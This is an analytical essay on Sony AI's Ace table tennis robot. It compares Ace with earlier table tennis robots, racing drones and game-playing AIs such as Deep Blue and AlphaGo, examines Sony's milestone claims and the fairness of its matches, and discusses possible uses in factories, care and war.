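Table tennis was also a competitive event at the Games for the first time. Twelve teams entered the same model of full-size humanoid, and the robots played one another. Ten external motion-capture cameras, eight overhead and two near the net, located the ball in place of cameras on the robots. The University of Hong Kong had designed its system around cameras on the robot's body but connected it to the external cameras for the competition, according to Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at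 WHRG*. The university's team lost the final 2–0 to a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Short balls caused particular trouble at the Games, because a humanoid that leans too far over the table can hit it or fall. Ace's base overhangs the table, so its racket can reach the net without this risk.

A G1 humanoid has since beaten a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, according to *From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026). External cameras tracked the ball and the opponent, and the robot's model of the ball left out spin. Its tested ability is well below that of DeepMind's robot, since it played only three games against one casual player, but it has learned to choose where to aim, which Ace has not.

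Dong and colleagues first trained the robot's strokes, then kept them fixed and trained a second network to choose among nine landing areas. They tested this network in simulation against simpler ways of choosing, with identical strokes on both sides. It won 82% of points against random choice and 73% against a rule that always aimed as far as possible from the opponent. Ace samples its shots, so it might also gain from learning where to aim, though probably less, because a professional covers the table much better than a simulated humanoid.

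### The robots side by side

| Robot | Opponents | Rules and serve | Ball speed and spin | Sensing | Body | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson's robot, 1988 | People and machines | Narrow table, high net | Up to about 10 m/s | Four cameras at 60 Hz | Six-joint industrial arm with a stick | Beat some people |
| Forpheus, 2019 | Visitors at trade fairs | Cooperative rallies; robot can serve | Identifies type of spin from a marked racket | Five cameras | Purpose-built rallying machine | Rallies, no match record |
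| Tübingen, 2019 | One person | Rallies on a full-size table | Works out spin from the ball's path | Frame cameras | Six-joint industrial arm | Returned varied spins in a rally |
| DeepMind, 2024 | 29 people, beginner to tournament level | Matches; human always serves | Weak against backspin | Cameras for the ball, motion capture for the opponent's racket | Six-joint industrial arm on two rails | Won 13 of 29 matches |
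| HITTER, 2025 | People and another humanoid | Cooperative rallies | Just over 5 m/s; ignores spin | Nine motion-capture cameras, taped ball | G1 humanoid | 106 consecutive shots |
| AgiBot A3, 2026 | Ding Ning | Exhibition rally | Just over 5 m/s | 20,000 Hz camera in the June demonstration | Full-size humanoid | Rally without a score |
| Humanoid Games, 2026 | Other robots | Matches; serves largely planned in advance | About 0.3 s to see and hit the ball | Ten motion-capture cameras | Same full-size humanoid for all teams | Peking University team won |
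| Dong and colleagues' G1, 2026 | One recreational player | Games to 11; serve has a fixed target | Ignores spin | External ball tracker and motion capture | G1 humanoid | Won 3 of 3 games |
| Ace, 2025–26 | Elite players and professionals | Near-standard matches; one-armed serve | Returned a ball at 19.6 m/s; measures spin | Nine frame cameras and three event-based sensors | Purpose-built eight-joint arm | Won 3 of 5 matches against elite players, later 17 of 24 against professionals |

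No two of these robots played the same person under the same conditions, so the table does not support a precise ranking. Ace is still clearly ahead of the rest, because it is the only one with recorded match wins against professionals and the only one that measured the full spin of an unmarked ball during such matches.

### Which differences matter

The other robots share several of Ace's features, so those features alone do not explain its success well. DeepMind's robot had the same number and type of joints, learned its strokes in simulation, and improved through repeated matches with people. HITTER ran on the real robot without further training and used a critic with extra information from the simulator, much like Ace's. It also had nine cameras, which took pictures almost twice as often as Ace's and were at least as accurate.

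DeepMind's controller adjusted its choice of skills to each opponent during the match, while Ace's software is not known to do so. Ace still beat stronger players than DeepMind's robot did, which suggests that the quality of each stroke mattered more than tactics at this level.

Three differences remain: Ace measures spin directly, its arm can swing the racket at more than 20 metres per second, and it serves. The evidence that measuring spin matters is particularly good. DeepMind's robot lost points to backspin, the Tübingen tests show how far predictions go wrong without a spin estimate, and the humanoids avoided the problem by playing slow balls. Arm speed matters because a robot can predict exactly where a smash will go and still reach it too late.

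Nobody can say how much Ace's spin readings, racket speed and serves each contributed to its results, because Sony AI introduced them together. The spin readings and racket speed also depend on each other, since Ace has to both predict the ball accurately and tilt the racket in time. Sony AI could separate the effects by having Ace play with its spin readings switched off, with its racket speed capped at that of an industrial arm, or against opponents who serve every point.

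In the Humanoid Games, all 12 teams had the same robot body and could use the same external cameras, so differences in their results came mostly from software. Organisers could similarly standardise comparisons of robot arms by having two robots play the same group of people in random order, under the same rules. Even a dozen shared opponents would allow a better comparison of Ace and DeepMind's robot than their separate records do.

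### Dürr's explanation

Bezmalinović reports that Dürr attributes the difference between Ace and earlier robots to engineering. Dürr says earlier teams often paired good cameras with off-the-shelf robots, while Ace took years of repeated work on perception, hardware and physical modelling.

Andersson, the Tübingen group and DeepMind all used industrial arms designed for other work, and the humanoid teams used general-purpose robots. This hardware therefore limited speed and reach in ways that better software could not overcome.

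Mülling and colleagues criticised earlier table tennis robots in 2011 as too specialised. Most had light structures, oversized motors and sliding joints to make fast movement easy, yet people still beat them comfortably. Like Sony AI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have more recently worked on the hardware. They built a light, powerful arm for the game, which Su and colleagues credit with precise strokes of several kinds. Engineers Ireland reports that the MIT team presented its experiments at a leading robotics conference.

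Mülling and colleagues thought robots should copy the way people move, and tested this with a seven-joint arm built roughly like a human one. The arm could return balls from a machine on a standard table, but its heavy wrist limited its acceleration. Ace went back to the approach they had criticised, with sliding joints and light parts, and added fast vision and learned control. Its results suggest that engineers in 1993 had the right mechanical design but lacked the sensors and software to make use of it.

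Dürr's explanation is therefore most convincing as a claim about the whole system. Earlier teams had optimised individual parts, but Sony AI worked on the sensors, arm, simulator and training together for five years, with image sensors from its parent company and regular access to strong players. The Hong Kong team started its project about eight months before the Games. Some of Ace's lead may reflect this difference in time and money rather than a better design, and comparing the finished robots cannot separate the two.

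## Sony's claim of a milestone after Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Sony AI presents Ace as the latest in a series of machines that have beaten people at games, after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Sony's own racing program, GT Sophy. Unlike those three, which played board games or a video game, Ace has to move a real object quickly to win. However, Sony has described what Ace was the first to do in several ways, and some of them are wrong.

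### The wording of the claim

In its April 2026 press release, Sony AI wrote that a robot had for the first time reached expert level in a "commonly played competitive sport in the physical world". In the subheading, it left out "commonly played" and called Ace the first robot to beat elite players in "competitive physical sport". Peter Stone, the company's chief scientist, made the broadest claim in Sony AI's longer account, calling Ace the first expert-level demonstration of real-world competitive play "across any sport".

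By June, after Ace's wins over ranked professionals, Sony AI had reworded the claim. The company now said that, to the best of its knowledge, Ace was the first autonomous robot to beat professional-level opponents in an "adversarial sport under official rules".

Sony probably included "commonly played" because of drone racing. Without those two words, the April claim is false.

### The drone that beat champion pilots

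In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a course of gates at more than 100 km/h, watching video from an onboard camera. In June 2022, Swift, an autonomous drone built by researchers from the University of Zurich and Intel, raced three champions in a hangar near Zurich. It won 15 of 25 races, according to the University of Zurich's *AI Drone beats Human World Champions*. *Nature* published a study of Swift in August 2023, almost three years before the study of Ace.

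Most of Sony's qualifiers fit Swift as well as Ace. Swift is a robot, it flew in the physical world, and drone racing is a competitive sport with leagues and championships. Its opponents also stood higher in their sport than Ace's do in table tennis. The University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted* lists Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League champion, Thomas Bitmatta, who won another international title that year, and Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. (With world titles dating from 2019, they were not necessarily the best pilots of 2022.)

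Swift won 60% of its races, the same rate as Ace's against elite players in April 2025. Swift's 95% confidence interval is narrower, at 39% to 79% compared with 15% to 95% for Ace, because Swift ran 25 races and Ace played five matches.

"Commonly played" distinguishes table tennis from drone racing by popularity, not by how hard each is for a robot. One could argue that popularity matters because a sport with more players has stronger competition at the top. The 200th-best player among millions may be closer to the limits of human ability than a champion among a few thousand. This makes Ace's wins more impressive than the rankings alone suggest, but drone racing still counts as a sport.

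Taken literally, the phrase could also apply to a robot runner, which Sony probably did not have in mind. Running is common, and O'Brien reports that three days before the press release, a humanoid robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record. Sony could answer that a runner can set a record without responding to anything an opponent does. It could also answer, less convincingly, that Ace's matches took place a year earlier or that nobody "plays" a half-marathon.

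The June wording is stronger because "adversarial" describes a technical difference between Ace and Swift, which "commonly played" does not. In table tennis, each shot is an attempt to make the next one difficult, and a player who ignores the opponent's shots cannot play. Swift had no information about the other drone and flew the course as fast as it could. The other drone could still get in its way, and four of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions with it, but most of the task was the same as flying alone.

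Drone racing also differs from table tennis because human pilots sit still and steer a machine. Both sides fly much the same hardware, so the race compares how well they control it. Ace had to compete against players' physical abilities, so Sony also had to build an arm fast enough for the game.

### Who controls the conditions

A drone has also beaten champions under conditions its makers did not control. In April 2025, the same month as Ace's matches for the *Nature* study, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. TU Delft calls this the first time a drone has beaten people in an international racing competition. The university credits Zurich with the earlier breakthrough but notes that the Zurich researchers controlled the track, the hardware and the surroundings. In Abu Dhabi, the organisers designed the track and the drone.

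The Delft drone beat three former world champions. DeGeurin (2026) also calls them former champions, so "the best humans" in the article's title, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, is an exaggeration.

By Delft's standard, Ace is still at the stage Swift reached in 2022, because Sony built the robot and the court and installed the cameras. Licensed umpires make the scoring more independent, but they don't test whether the robot would work elsewhere. Autonomous drones took just under three years to go from racing in Zurich's hangar to winning at an outside event.

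The South Korean pilot Minchan Kim has since beaten an autonomous drone, winning a best-of-nine final 5–4 in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. A different team, TII Racing, built that drone, so the result does not show that Kim would have beaten Delft's.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and GT Sophy

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Sony AI's account gives the year as 1998, and both University of Zurich articles give 1996. In 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2.

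| System | Opponents | Contest | What the machine could observe | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion | Six games, won 3½–2½ | The whole board, with moves entered by an operator | First match win by a computer over a reigning world chess champion |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | Five games, won 4–1 | The whole board, with moves entered by an operator | Neural networks judged positions that programmers could not capture in rules |
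| GT Sophy, published in 2022 | Four of the best *Gran Turismo* drivers | Three team races in October 2021, won 104–52 on points | Exact data from the game about its car, the track and nearby cars | Learned to race close to other cars at the limit of grip |
| Ace, early 2026 | Eight professionals, including women ranked 26th and 31st | Best-of-three matches, won 17 of 24 | The ball's position, speed and spin, measured by 12 sensors around the court | A physical arm answered a skilled opponent's shots |

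Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world, and AlphaGo beat a winner of 18 international titles. Ace has beaten ranked professionals, but no reigning world champion and nobody who was in the top ten when they played. ScienceAlert also notes that Ace has not reached the level in table tennis that AlphaGo and Deep Blue reached in their games. According to Bezmalinović, Stone compared Ace with Deep Blue when he presented the project but acknowledged that the robot was not yet at the level of world champions.

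The famous matches were short, however, and are weaker statistical evidence than Ace's record. Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three. If the two had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have won at least two of the three decisive games half the time. A player only as strong as its opponent would equal or better AlphaGo's 4–1 score 19% of the time, and Swift's 15 wins in 25 races 21% of the time. For Ace's 17 wins in 24 matches, the figure is 3%, although several of those matches were against the same people, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

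People accepted the earlier results as milestones mainly because the computers had beaten top players. Even one win over Kasparov in a long public match showed that a computer could play at his level. Later programs were clearly stronger than human players. In 2017, an improved AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. Ace's longer record shows that it can regularly beat good professionals, a different achievement from beating the best player once.

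Kasparov also shared a disadvantage with most of Ace's opponents. He complained that he could not study Deep Blue's recent games before the match, while its programmers could study his whole career. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, so nobody found out how he would have done with preparation, but Sony can still test how players do against Ace after studying its play.

GT Sophy is the earlier system closest to Ace, whose training uses Sophy's privileged critic. The two also have similar histories. Sophy lost a team contest against top drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won easily in October after further training. On its project page, Sony AI describes Ace as bringing the foundation laid by Sophy into the real world.

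Real racing cars show how large that step can be. Maher (2026) reports in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that driverless cars were still a few seconds slower than human drivers around a circuit in September 2026. Sophy had won in a simulated car almost five years earlier. Other teams built the real cars with different software, so the comparison does not directly test Sophy's methods, but it supports Sony's view that success in a video game does not easily carry over to a physical machine.

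Sony's list of milestones goes from GT Sophy to Ace and omits Swift, which had already taken AI from virtual games to physical sport. Ace extended that progress to a sport in which the opponent determines, several times a second, what the robot has to do next.

### Whether the contest was fair

John Billingsley, the pioneer of robot table tennis contests, told O'Brien that he did not want to "belittle the achievement" but that Sony had approached the task "mob-handed" and with "sledgehammer techniques". He objected mainly to the cameras, which give Ace a view that no human player has.

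Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, told O'Brien that the team had kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. Ace would then have to win through "decision-making and tactics and, to some extent, skill".

His reply is fairly convincing about the arm. Ace's racket speed is only slightly above that of elite players' smashes, and in April 2025 its fastest shot was slower than the fastest one it returned. An AFP report published by Channels TV, *AI table tennis robot can beat elite players says Sony* (2026), describes the robot as being as big as a table tennis table, but its size doesn't give it more reach than a person, who can run to balls well outside the 3.6 m square that Ace covers.

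The reply does not address an objection about sensing. Peter Dürr, the project's leader, told Dunham that Ace's reaction time and its reading of spin are both "superhuman". A heading on Sony's project page combines "Superhuman Perception" with "Seeing Like a Professional Athlete", which cannot both be accurate. A professional cannot read spin from the ball's logo as Ace does, so Ace largely avoids a part of the game that human players spend years learning.

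Spranger's emphasis on tactics is also hard to reconcile with how Ace works, since its software samples a type of shot instead of planning how to win the rally. Dürr claimed in the press release that Ace had won by "matching or exceeding the reaction time and decision making of humans". The evidence supports the claim about reaction time but is much weaker on decision-making, because fast, accurate strokes could have won the same matches with quite simple decisions.

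Sony has already run a test of this kind on GT Sophy. Sophy reacts in about 25 milliseconds, so the researchers retrained it with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions were still faster than the best human drivers in time trials on an empty track, so quick reactions were not essential to Sophy's speed.

Ace would probably do much worse in such a test. A driver with slow reactions can plan for the bends of a racetrack because they are fixed, whereas in table tennis the opponent chooses where the ball goes. With a human delay of about 230 milliseconds, Ace could not wait to see a fast shot before responding and would have to learn to anticipate it from the opponent's movements, as people do. The test would show how much of Ace's success depends on not having to anticipate shots this way.

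The drones are closer to their human rivals in what they can observe. Swift relied on a camera on the drone, as its opponents did. It also had motion sensors and reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs. Delft's drone, which ran software called MonoRace, also had a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors, with no satellite positioning or outside tracking, according to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*. In drone racing, a robot guided by cameras around the course would be considered to have an unfair advantage.

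Nobody asked IBM to slow down Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second, because the question was whether a computer could beat the champion by any means. If Ace's matches are meant to answer the same kind of question, its cameras are a legitimate part of the machine. But Deep Blue had the same information about the board as Kasparov. If Ace is supposed to show that a robot can outplay people with comparable information, its sensors are a serious problem, and limits on the arm's speed and reach don't solve it.

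Some experts made a different criticism in the *Financial Times*, according to a summary by AI Directory. They cautioned that Ace worked in a controlled setting where it could see almost everything it needed, unlike a robot working among people in messy surroundings. This limits what Ace's success implies for other robots, even if every player thought the contest was fair.

### Factories, care and war

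Dürr told Dunham that similar techniques could be useful in manufacturing, service robots, sport, entertainment and "safety-critical physical domains". Sony AI also suggests uses in assistive robots and rehabilitation. Stone compared Ace to the Apollo programme, whose value lay less in immediate products than in the technologies that came out of it. Sony AI has not announced a trial of Ace's methods in any of these areas.

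Factories are the most plausible of these settings. A factory can install fixed cameras, control the lighting and handle the same parts for months, so it resembles Ace's court more than a home does. A robot there might catch or grasp parts that slide, roll or arrive at irregular intervals, whereas today's machines need everything in a known place. Kartikeya Walia, the engineering lecturer, sees adapting to irregular objects as the main difficulty in manufacturing. Ace has not had to do this, since every ball it hits has the same size, weight and shape.

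Walia also argues that Ace's quick reactions suggest robots could work safely beside people, without the barriers that surround most industrial robots. The matches are weak evidence for this because the net and the rules kept players out of Ace's side of the court. Fast reactions would help a robot stop before it hits someone, but only if its sensors and software track people as well as Ace's track the ball. A heavy arm also takes time to stop, however quickly the computer sends the command.

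Assistance and rehabilitation differ even more from table tennis. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to hold the person for several seconds and adjust its force as they move. Ace touches the ball with its racket only for an instant, and its reward depends on where the ball lands. Reacting within 20 milliseconds would rarely be the main difficulty in such work, though light, precise arms and better motion sensors might still be useful.

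O'Brien, not Sony, raises the possibility of military use, writing that it is "not hard to imagine" such fast and perceptive hardware in war. The comparison has a technical basis, since returning a smash means predicting the path of a fast object and moving a machine to meet it, and a weapon that intercepts drones has to do much the same. But the weapon would have to work outdoors, over much greater distances, and against targets that can steer, whereas physics alone determines a ball's path once it leaves the racket.

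Racing drones are more directly connected to military technology than Ace is, because they carry their sensors and computers on board. Dajani reports that the championship Kim won was part of an exhibition where defence companies present autonomous systems.

### Tasks without a precise simulator or a fixed court

Sony AI attributes much of Ace's improvement in 2026 to retraining, which it considers an advantage of systems that learn. Retraining is quick only when a simulator already exists, and a table tennis ball is unusually easy to simulate because it is round and nearly rigid, has a size and weight fixed by the rules, and touches things only briefly. Even so, Sony AI needed tens of thousands of recorded flights and bounces, and the improved model still misplaced a typical shot by 15 cm.

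A towel, a cable or a bag of shopping can bend in countless ways, which makes it harder to describe with a few equations. The result is also hard to score. A computer can immediately detect whether a ball landed on the table, but somebody has to define what counts as a well-folded towel or a comfortable lift out of bed. Without an accurate simulator and a clear reward, the privileged critic is of little use, because its advantage comes from access to the exact state of the simulated world.

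The cycle of testing and correction may be easier to transfer. A team could train a robot in a rough simulator, let it try the task under supervision, record where the predictions were wrong, and improve the model. This took Sony AI five years for table tennis, with skilled opponents playing difficult shots. In a warehouse, difficult cases would come up during ordinary work, but each failure might damage something.

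Drone researchers have already had to work without a laboratory's precise measurements. TU Delft reports that its team redesigned its training and how it learns about a drone's motion, using data from the drone's own sensors. The group has also worked on domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that a policy can cope with machines that differ from the model. This usually reduces performance on any one machine, because the policy cannot rely on exact values. Ace may be less able to tolerate that loss, because it has to meet a small ball with its racket at the right angle, while a racing drone can pass anywhere through a gate.

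The Delft drone also needed little computing power. 张 reports that a small neural network on its flight controller sent 500 commands a second directly to the motors. Ace sends twice as many but relies on computers and sensors installed around the court. A mobile robot in a home or on a building site would need a setup closer to the drone's.

These drones can still fail when their surroundings change. According to the University of Zurich, Swift failed when the hangar was brighter than it had been in training. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team that lost to Kim, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that air from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors. In the deciding race, her team's drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim had also fallen during the contest but was able to continue.

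A tennis exhibition in August 2026 showed how hard it is for a robot to play without a fixed base. A humanoid made by the Chinese company Galbot exchanged forehands and backhands with the former champion Zheng Jie, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026). When she sent over a high, looping ball, the robot had to move from side to side, lost its balance and fell on its back, then got up within seconds. Ace avoids this problem because its slides keep it upright and its computers always have the position of its base.
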